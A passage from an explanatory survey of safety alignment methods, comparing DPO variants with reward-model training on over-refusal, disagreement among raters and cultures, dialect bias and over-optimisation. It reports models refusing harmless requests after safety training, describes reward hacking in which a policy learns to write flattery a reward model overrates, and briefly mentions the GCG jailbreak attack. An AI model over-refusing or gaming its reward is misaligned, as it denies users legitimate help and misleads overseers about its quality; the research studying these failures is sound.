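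Suppose the dangerous answer scores 2 higher than the refusal on helpfulness, so that 88% of annotators find it more helpful, but 6 lower on safety. If w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety, the optimal gap in implicit reward is 2w − 6(1 − w). The gap is 1.2 in favour of the dangerous answer when w is 0.9, zero when w is 0.75, and 2 in favour of the refusal when w is 0.5.

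MODPO favours the refusal less directly than SafeDPO does. If an annotator picked the dangerous answer, the loss for that label still falls as the answer becomes more probable. But at w = 0.5 that loss starts at only 0.002, compared with 0.69 in plain DPO, so the label has almost no influence. A label from one of the 12% of annotators who picked the refusal starts with a loss of 6 and has much more influence. If every annotator had picked the dangerous answer, nothing in the loss for this pair would favour the refusal, and the model would have to learn to refuse from other pairs.

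Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and on answering questions from reference texts. They trained a series of models, each weighting the objectives differently, to map the trade-offs. MODPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards and used about a third of the computation. They did not compare it with Safe RLHF, which uses an adjustable multiplier.

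### Safer, but at what cost to ordinary answers?

Many papers on direct safety training never measure over-refusal, and their gains can be hard to interpret. Balanced DPO, or B-DPO, is an example. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, balance the preferred response against the rejected one, not helpfulness against safety. They estimate how strongly the model connects each response with the prompt by measuring how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token. They call this quantity the mutual information, I. Training on pairs with similar values produced safer models than training on pairs with very different ones, so B-DPO multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by

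λ(preferred) = 2 · I(rejected)^α / (I(preferred)^α + I(rejected)^α)

λ(rejected) = 2 · I(preferred)^α / (I(preferred)^α + I(rejected)^α)

With α at 1.5, the value Zhao and colleagues chose, a preferred response with twice the mutual information of the rejected one gets a weight of 0.52, and the rejected one gets 1.48. A further factor keeps the size of each update the same as in DPO. These weights are unrelated to the multiplier in Safe RLHF.

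On harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, Qwen2-7B responded safely 84.0% of the time after DPO, 86.5% after SafeDPO and 92.0% after B-DPO. Under GCG, an automated attack that adds strings of characters to a request, the rates for Mistral 7B were 65.3%, 46.7% and 81.8%, respectively. Scores for mathematics and factual knowledge hardly changed. B-DPO may also refuse more harmless requests, but the XSTest results wouldn't show this because Zhao and colleagues used only the unsafe half of that test. B-DPO has no separate scoring model, although Zhao and colleagues used safety labels to build the preference pairs for unsafe prompts.

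Cherednichenko and Klypa did measure over-refusal. Their method, Suan, adds two loss terms together. The first is

−log σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected) + τ)

It resembles the DPO loss but leaves out the reference model. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, however well the model already ranks it. In Suan, with τ at 1, a pair whose preferred response is already 100 times as probable gets a weight of about 0.004, so training spends little effort on it. The second term, multiplied by β, is the sum over both responses of

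log cosh(½ log(π / π_ref))

This term is zero when a response is as probable as it was in the reference model, and it grows as the probability rises or falls from there. It therefore counteracts likelihood displacement, which the DPO loss permits.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight models, each from a different family and with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the models' average results. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, while the XSTest and OR-Bench requests used here are harmless. An AI judge rated the quality of answers to ordinary requests from AlpacaEval from 1 to 5.

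| Training | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO and SafeDPO removed most of the harmful responses but refused many more harmless requests and gave worse answers to ordinary ones. After DPO, Mistral refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching. Suan kept the SFT model's quality and most of its willingness to answer, but it was less safe than DPO on HarmBench for all eight models.

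Response length may be part of the reason. Suan compares the total log-probabilities of whole responses, and a short refusal usually has a much higher probability than a long harmful answer. A pair made up of these two responses would have almost no weight, even if the model still needed to learn from it. That would lead to fewer false refusals but more harmful answers.

The tuning favoured Suan because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using benchmarks that they also report results on, but ran the other methods with their published defaults. However, when they varied β for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO on Llama 3.1, Suan still refused less and gave better answers than the other two at every value.

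How much direct training increases over-refusal seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Models trained with DPO on harmlessness labels refused 4% of XSTest's harmless requests in Kim and colleagues' experiment and 25% in this one. Over-refusal was rare in the experiments by Janiak and colleagues, who mixed general instructions with their safety pairs. A dataset of mostly dangerous prompts gives a model few examples of when not to refuse, so adding ordinary prompts may reduce over-refusal more than a new loss function would.

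Cherednichenko and Klypa tested only direct methods, so the Suan results cannot show whether a separate reward model avoids the problem. The closest evidence is the XSTest comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which Safe RLHF and DPO on harmlessness labels had similar rates of over-refusal.

### What can a developer change later?

Developers often find after training that a model is too cautious or not cautious enough. How much work it takes to fix this depends on the method.

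| Method | Labels or scores needed | Setting to change | What to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, safety labels | Limit on average cost | Reinforcement learning |
| Multi-objective GRPO | A score for each quality | Weight of each quality | Reinforcement learning |
| MODPO | Helpfulness comparisons, a safety reward model | Weight w | Direct training |
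| SafeDPO | Helpfulness comparisons, safety labels | Margin Δ | Direct training |
| B-DPO | Pairs built with safety labels | None for this balance | Direct training |
| Suan | Pairs built with safety labels | β, which sets closeness to the SFT model | Direct training |

Separate scores give a developer more control, as supporters of reward models argue. With Safe RLHF, a developer can tighten the limit without changing the labels, the reward model or the cost model, but has to repeat reinforcement learning on the policy. MODPO also keeps its reward model when the weight changes, and each new run takes about as much compute as ordinary DPO. SafeDPO is the least flexible, because its margin changes the strength of the training signal but not the target. To make a SafeDPO model less cautious, a developer would probably have to change the labels or add harmless prompts.

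All of these adjustments require separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If annotators give only one overall preference per pair, neither the developer nor a reward model trained on those labels can recover how much each contributed. Later control therefore depends most on what the developer decides to ask the annotators, before choosing a training method.

Changing what counts as harmful is harder. If a company decides that its model may now discuss drug doses, its old safety labels for those responses are wrong. Unless its rewards come from written rules that it can edit, the company must relabel the responses and train again. Safe RLHF adds a step because the cost model must be retrained too.

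Some methods change the balance without further training of the policy. DPO soups, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, trains one model on helpfulness labels and another on harmlessness labels, then averages their parameters in whatever proportion the developer wants. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method, LARA, that leaves the model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Best-of-N sampling chooses among finished responses using any weighting of the reward and cost scores, but it made the SFT model only slightly safer in experiments by Janiak and colleagues.

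## What does each method learn when people and cultures disagree?

Separate labels help when helpfulness and safety conflict, but people also disagree about what is helpful, rude or harmful. Standard reward-model training and DPO both handle this disagreement by fitting one score for everyone. Under ideal conditions they produce the same policy, which tends to favour the majority. Developers can avoid this with either approach if they record who gave each label.

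### A 60/40 split

Suppose a user asks whether to move in with a partner before marriage. This prompt is value-laden, meaning that answering it requires a normative judgement as well as facts. Response A encourages the move, and response B advises against it. Of the people who label this pair, 60% belong to a group that always prefers A, and 40% to a group that always prefers B.

The labels show only that A wins 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A reward model learns this difference directly, and DPO learns it as a difference in implicit reward. Both would learn the same difference if there were no groups and everyone leaned slightly towards A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility of a "mythical" user. In this example, nobody has the mild preference that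 the score represents.

The policy then amplifies the majority's lead. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy makes A 1.5^(1/β) times as probable as B, where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

With β at 0.1, even a 55/45 split would lead the model to write A 88% of the time at the exact optimum, although training usually stops before the policy reaches it. β values this low are realistic, since Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 for PPO.

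A single score can be enough if the prompt shows whose norms apply. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) collected norms from the 22 Arab League countries. The preferred advice on alcohol ranges from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia to fairly liberal advice in Lebanon, and holding hands in public is acceptable in Lebanon but discouraged in Egypt. Each prompt in their dataset is tied to a country, so a reward model or a DPO policy can learn a different answer for each. A single score becomes a problem when the prompt leaves out the country or when people in the same country disagree.

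### How strongly people feel

A comparison also doesn't show how much the outcome matters to each person. In the same example, suppose the majority values A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. B would then do far more good overall, with an average value of 0.4 compared with 0.06 for A.

Gölz and colleagues analyse this problem by giving each person their own Bradley–Terry model. If u is the value that a person places on a response, between 0 and 1, then

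P(this person prefers A to B) = σ(k · (u(A) − u(B)))

The number k sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but here β is the strength of the KL penalty.) When k is 5, A wins only 38% of all comparisons in the example, because members of the majority only slightly prefer A and often pick B. When k is 20, they nearly always pick A, so it wins 53%. More reliable choices can therefore lead to a worse result, because they reveal less about how strongly people feel.

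Even unlimited data may not solve this if each person labels only one pair. Suppose k is 10, and 4.8% of people value response X at 1 and every other response at 0. Everyone else values X at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50/50, so no method can learn from these comparisons that X's average value is five times that of any other response.

Gölz and colleagues call the loss distortion. It is the highest average value that a policy could achieve, divided by the average value that the trained policy does achieve, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

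(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Without a KL constraint, the distortion of reward-model training is at most the square of this number. The same bound applies to DPO because the two methods are equivalent in this analysis.

| k | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for reward-model training and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

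With a KL constraint, distortion can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, A, B and C. C is very common in the comparisons, but the reference model almost never produces it, so the constraint in effect limits the policy to A and B. Nearly all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C. Most people like C best and get a little value from A, while a tiny minority loves B. Because of the minority's votes, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets the higher score and the policy produces it nearly all the time.

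Gopalan and colleagues found that when everyone shares the same preferences, reward-model training, unlike DPO, can give the same result whatever mix of pairs it learns from. Reward-model training can lose this advantage when people disagree, because there may be no single set of scores that fits all the comparisons, and then the mix of pairs affects its result too.

A third approach, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), uses how often people prefer one response to another, rather than a score for each response. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without a KL constraint. Their results concern worst cases, so they don't show how much ordinary users lose when a developer uses DPO or a reward model.

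### Separate scores for separate groups

A developer can also replace the single score with several reward models, one for each group of raters. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this and trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Suppose the reward models for the 60% and 40% groups give these scores to A, B and a third response, C, which sets out both views.

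| Response | Score from the 60% group | Score from the 40% group | Weighted average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A or B, half the time each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A policy that maximises the average score writes A, while one that maximises the lower score writes C. Maximising the lower score protects minorities, but it gives a very small group as much influence as a very large one. If 1% of raters objected to every response except a refusal, this approach could make the model refuse everyone.

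If the developer knows each rater's group, direct training can use groups too, for example by minimising the largest DPO loss among the groups instead of the average loss, as ordinary training does. This is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because inconsistent labelling within a group can be enough to give it a high loss, and training then concentrates on a group whose labels the model can't fit.

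When the groups are unknown, the developer can estimate them during training. The procedure starts with a guess about the groups and uses each rater's labels to calculate how likely that person is to belong to each one. It then trains one DPO policy per group, weighting each preference pair by the probability that its rater belongs to that group, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The same procedure works with reward models.

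Either version needs several labels from each rater. If everyone labels a single pair, two firmly opposed camps split 60/40 produce the same data as a population in which everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A. With two similar questions per person, the cases differ: members of the camps would give matching answers every time, while undecided people would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Gölz and colleagues likewise consider it impossible to sort unlabelled users into groups from one comparison each. A developer who expects disagreement should therefore record which rater gave which label, whatever training method they use later.

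A model with information about its users can give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) introduces a method for this called GLHF. It keeps a separate distribution over responses for each group, such as women or parents, and uses a weighted mixture of these distributions for a user who belongs to several groups. With enough data, GLHF guarantees every group the same distortion bound that NLHF achieves for the population as a whole.

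Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on two sets of ratings. 3,369 people rated four coffees, and Claude Haiku 4.5, playing 16 personas, rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The training data contained one simulated comparison per person. The table shows the distortion for the group that fared worst.

| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
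| NLHF, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF, same policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| GLHF, policy depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment, training one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group worse off than choosing at random. The experiment did not include DPO or a reward model, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing a response. GLHF also requires each user's group memberships to produce an answer, and some users may not want to reveal them.

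### What models learned from 27,375 ratings

The largest experiment on disagreement seems to contradict the common view. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender, written by a model without safety filters, and rated them on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases.

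Some of the disagreement was related to raters' gender and race. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants'. The same rater could also find a response both emotionally aware and toxic, which happened with about a fifth of the responses rated emotionally aware.

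Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the combined toxicity and emotional awareness ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for both qualities from 0 to 1. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO lowered toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029.

The supplement shows why this is not a test of a reward model. For DPO, Ali and colleagues paired higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones. For GRPO, they converted the ratings into rewards with a fixed table. On toxicity, a response received 1.0 if the rater strongly disagreed that it was toxic, 0.8 for "disagree", 0.5 for "neutral", 0.2 for "agree" and 0 for "strongly agree". GRPO needs a reward for every new response the policy generates, but people had rated only the original responses. Ali and colleagues don't describe a trained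 reward model or any other way to rate the new ones.

GRPO may also have barely changed the models. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, none of the seven GRPO models gained or lost more than two correct answers compared with its base model. With DPO on the same combined ratings, the changes ranged from a loss of 13 to a gain of 22. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate or a working reward model might have done much better. The experiment still shows that DPO can learn from contested ratings and that GRPO doesn't automatically do better on values.

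Its more useful result concerns how to combine the ratings. Ali and colleagues trained DPO models on the toxicity ratings in five ways.

| Ratings used for each response | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| Their average | −0.229 |
| The most common one | −0.158 |
| One rater's | −0.146 |
| Only if all raters agreed | −0.039 |

With the same algorithm, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, which is over half the gap between DPO and GRPO in the same study. Part of the gain could come from having more training data, but averaging did nearly as well even though, like majority voting, it leaves only one label per response. Majority voting probably did badly because three people choosing among five options often have no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Toxicity also fell more with a five-option scale (0.242) than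 with a two-option scale (0.198).

The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini assigned the emotional awareness scores, and its scoring may match some groups' views of emotional awareness better than others'. Two experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but on only 50 responses.

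### Harm and helpfulness across languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, distinguished between global harms, which people recognise anywhere, and local harms, which people need knowledge of a culture to recognise. Asking how many detergent capsules would kill someone is a global harm. Asking why the Badjao shouldn't go to school is a local one, because it targets an indigenous group in the Philippines that the education system has neglected. Native speakers wrote roughly 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages, and the team tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23, in six of them.

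DPO after SFT reduced harmful responses to global prompts by 64.2% and to local ones by 59.7%. This suggests that direct training can handle culturally specific harms almost as well as familiar ones, although local harms rose in French. However, SFT on the preferred responses alone achieved almost the same reductions (65.1% and 60.1%). DPO did better than SFT on general helpfulness, beating the original model 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% for SFT.

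The choice of prompts made a larger difference. When the safety data contained only local harms, the DPO model responded harmfully to 7.6% of local prompts and 8.0% of global ones. With both kinds in the data, the rates were 10.6% and 12.9%.

These rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, which were much more lenient than those of native speakers. On a sample of responses that both judged, the models ranked in the same order, but the two sets of rates were very different.

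| Training | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| DPO without the extra SFT | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| DPO after SFT | 14.4% | 30.5% |

A developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would miss about half of the harm that native speakers saw. The same problem could affect a reward model or an AI labeller for DPO, because reward modelling and DPO both learn whatever standard the labels contain.

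Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, also started from Aya 23 but, unlike Aakanksha and colleagues, trained some models with reinforcement learning. They compared DPO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. RLOO resembles GRPO but has no clipping. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often each trained model beat the original across 23 languages. It could also declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

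| Preference data | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% | 46.4% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8% | 54.4% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2% | 53.4% |

RLOO beat DPO with every dataset. When the training data covered five languages, RLOO led by 11.6 points on languages outside that set. With the largest dataset, its overall lead shrank to three points, and DPO was ahead in English, 57.5% to 53.0%. RLOO's results in that run began to get worse after half a pass through the data, possibly because training had begun to exploit errors in the reward model.

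The same reward model labelled DPO's pairs and scored RLOO's responses, so having a reward model can't explain RLOO's lead. A more likely reason is that RLOO learned from responses the model generated during training. DPO learned from pairs written by two other models, one of which wrote in English and had its responses machine-translated into the other languages. The reward model ranked the translated response lower 91% of the time, so DPO mostly learned to avoid text that reads like a translation. The KL penalty also differed, with a β of 0.5 for DPO and 0.01 for RLOO, although Dang and colleagues tried several settings for both.

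This experiment measured general instruction following in many languages. Its test prompts exclude cultural and geographic references by design, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model more culturally sensitive.

### Norms and values across countries

Newer work tests cultural norms more directly, but mostly without a separate reward model. *PLURAL*, a 2026 dataset for value alignment, comes with a separate DPO model for each country. Liang and colleagues built 15,530 training pairs of encouraged and discouraged behaviour, in English and Arabic, and compared SFT, DPO and KTO. An AI judge rated cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5.

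The best method depended on the base model. In English, KTO raised Llama 3.1 8B from 3.23 to 3.95, while DPO raised it to 3.78. DPO raised Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, from 3.41 to 4.33, while KTO left it almost unchanged at 3.42. When Liang and colleagues added a second cultural dataset, SFT outperformed DPO on both models. Imitation may therefore be enough for norms that people can write down, and preference training of any kind may add little.

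One comparison does include reinforcement learning. In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer survey questions as people from 14 countries would. Each prompt described a person by country and up to four attributes, such as gender and education. The score measures how closely the model's answers match those of real respondents, and was about 81 before training. The training data came from the World Values Survey. The test used held-out data from that survey for Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and a different survey for the other 11 countries. With two attributes per person, the average changes in score were as follows.

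| Training | All 14 countries | Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria | Other 11 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.3 | +1.7 | −0.1 |
| PPO | −1.0 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| GRPO | +2.3 | +9.4 | +0.4 |

The best method, GRPO, and the worst, PPO, both use reinforcement learning, so the results don't favour reinforcement learning in general. About 87% of GRPO's total gain came from the three African countries, where the test data most resembled the training data. In the other 11 countries, GRPO was only half a point ahead of DPO. Recorded survey answers can serve as the reward, so success on this task doesn't depend on a learned reward model. Matching survey answers is also different from giving tactful advice about a wedding or a funeral.

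None of these studies uses the same cultural judgements to train one model with DPO and another with a separate reward model, then compares their responses to culturally sensitive requests. We therefore don't know whether a separate reward model helps with cultural sensitivity. Researchers could test this by fitting a reward model to the pairs from Liang and colleagues, running PPO or GRPO on the same prompts, and asking people from each country to judge the responses alongside those from DPO. Adding iterative DPO with labels from the same reward model would show whether any difference came from training on fresh responses.

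### Prejudice that neither method removed

Some biases may survive both kinds of training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied covert bias, which appears when a model reacts to a dialect without any mention of race. They gave Llama 3 8B the same message in African American English and in Standard American English, followed by words such as "He is", and measured how likely the model was to continue with various personality traits. For each trait, they averaged

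log( P(trait after African American English) / P(trait after Standard American English) )

over thousands of messages. A score of 0 means that the dialect makes no difference, and a score of 0.69 means that the trait is about twice as likely after African American English.

Barnhart and colleagues trained the model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with DPO, ORPO and RLOO. For RLOO they used an existing reward model that ranked among the top ten on a public leaderboard. None of the three methods much changed the traits the model associated with each dialect. It still associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. In a related test on jobs, it associated African American English with less prestigious ones. Overt bias, measured by naming a racial group in the prompt, was easier to change.

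DPO shifted the associations less when SFT came first. The average change in trait scores was 0.175 without SFT and 0.053 with it. More training and other preference datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, also left the covert pattern largely intact.

This is probably because the labels contain little information about the bias, and a reward model trained on them can't add any. Raters compared two responses to one prompt, but to notice the bias they would have had to compare how the model responded to two speakers. Barnhart and colleagues also translated the preference data into African American English. This changed the scores, but the overall pattern remained, perhaps because translation changed the dialect of the examples without adding labels about how the model should treat people who speak it.

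## What goes wrong with a separate reward model?

A separate reward model can't remove a bias that can't be detected from its labels, and it can add errors of its own. Some of the responses it scores highest are good, but it overrates others. Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, happens when the policy learns to write the overrated ones. This is the main argument against the two-stage approach, although direct training has a version of the same problem.

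### How a rising score can hide falling quality

Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference model writes a poor response 50% of the time, a good one 49.9% of the time, and an odd one consisting only of flattery 0.1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the poor response at 0 and the good one at 2. Its training data contained nothing like the odd response, and it scores that one at 5, although the true value is −3. The table applies the formula for the optimal policy as the KL penalty, β, gets weaker.

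| β | Share of odd responses | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 4.9 | −2.9 |

A little optimisation against the reward model helps, because the policy mostly moves from poor responses to good ones. With more optimisation, the score keeps rising while quality collapses, so a developer who watched only the score would think training was going well. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as the typical pattern.

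Measuring the pattern with people would take a new round of ratings at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the preference pairs, a proxy reward model learned from those labels, and the team optimised a policy against the proxy while tracking the gold score. With reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

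gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and a and b are constants. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back where it started at about 148. Gao and colleagues found that the constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so developers may be able to estimate in advance how far they can train against a larger one.

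Policies often exploit ordinary errors in the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi attribute long-winded responses to a combination of too weak a penalty and reward models that overrate length. Over-refusal can have a similar cause, as in the PPO run by Xu, Fu and colleagues whose reward model was trained only on safety. The risk is greater when the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, and in theory DPO also has the advantage in that case.

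### Direct training over-optimises too

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can also be overoptimised, even though it has no separate score to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a direct method that stops widening the gap within a pair once it reaches a set margin) with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

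With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When the penalty was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to deterioration. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

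The cause probably differs from the cause in reinforcement learning. DPO's loss does not determine the probability of unfamiliar responses, as in the three-response example by Xu, Fu and colleagues. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on one preference between two paths through a decision tree, all three direct methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

They also found that as the probability of preferred responses fell, summaries improved at first and got worse only beyond a certain point. Likelihood displacement is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has been trained for too long.

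### Which failure comes sooner, and which is easier to notice?

These experiments don't establish which approach fails sooner. Gao and colleagues published before DPO existed, and Rafailov and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning. DPO declined after a quarter of a pass, and the RLOO run by Dang and colleagues began to get worse after half a pass, but these timings can't be compared directly because the two studies used different models, data and penalties.

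DPO's failure is probably harder to notice. Rafailov and colleagues found that, within each model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the quality of the summaries. A developer can measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but has to generate and judge responses to find out whether it has moved too far.

The score in reinforcement learning is also misleading, because it rises during reward hacking. But the policy writes responses throughout training, so developers can catch the hacking if they read the highest-scoring responses or check them with another reward model not used in training. In the example above, a quick look at the top-scoring responses would reveal the flattery.

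### The values a reward model carries

Even without reward hacking, a policy can pick up whatever values its reward model has. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten high-ranking open reward models to score possible answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, which held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

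Two reward models from the same developer, one built from Gemma and the other from Llama, gave very different scores. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "love" and "wonder" highest, and slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and fragments of computer code and the word "homosexuals" lowest.

The team then compared the ten models' rankings with those from Elo Everything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. On average, a reward model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models agreed on about 78%. Some of the gaps in rank were very large. The ranks below are out of more than 7,000 items.

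| Item | Rank according to people | Average rank according to reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training can teach a reward model to mark down the mere name of a minority group, because such names appear often in the rejected responses of safety datasets. DPO would learn from the same responses, so it may have the same problem, but they did not test that. The website's users are also not a representative sample, and one-word answers leave out the context that would make a term appropriate or offensive.

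Some of the differences come from the language model that the reward model was trained from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then leveled off. Making it small took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and two publicly released reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000.

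A policy trained with DPO inherits values from its starting model, just as a reward model does. Training with a separate reward model adds a second possible source of values, because developers often use a reward model from a different family than the policy.

Reward models can also have political and social leanings. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that all the open reward models tested gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. Of 12 reward models trained only to recognise true statements, 11 also did, even after the researchers removed explicitly political content from the training data.

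In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models differed greatly in how well they matched people overall, but mostly agreed on which groups they matched best, including people from the South and people with less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt did not reliably steer the scores towards that group's views. Both studies tested UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, so a reward model's apparent politics may depend on how researchers test it.

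### Testing a reward model before it trains anything

Researchers could make these findings without training a policy, which is also an argument for separate reward models. Christian and colleagues count the loss of this opportunity as a drawback of DPO.

Audits of a DPO policy's implicit reward are also noisier, because the log-ratio can be very large for tokens that both models almost never write. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in ten million, the log-ratio is 4.6, whereas a token whose probability rises from 20% to 40%, a real change in behaviour, has a log-ratio of only 0.69. Christian and colleagues had to multiply each log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models to find the differences that matter.

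Audits of separate reward models can mislead too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models on pairs of sentences, one that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it. The average result for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, hid a bias.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs in which the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Occupation | 58% |
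| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |
| All four | 51% |

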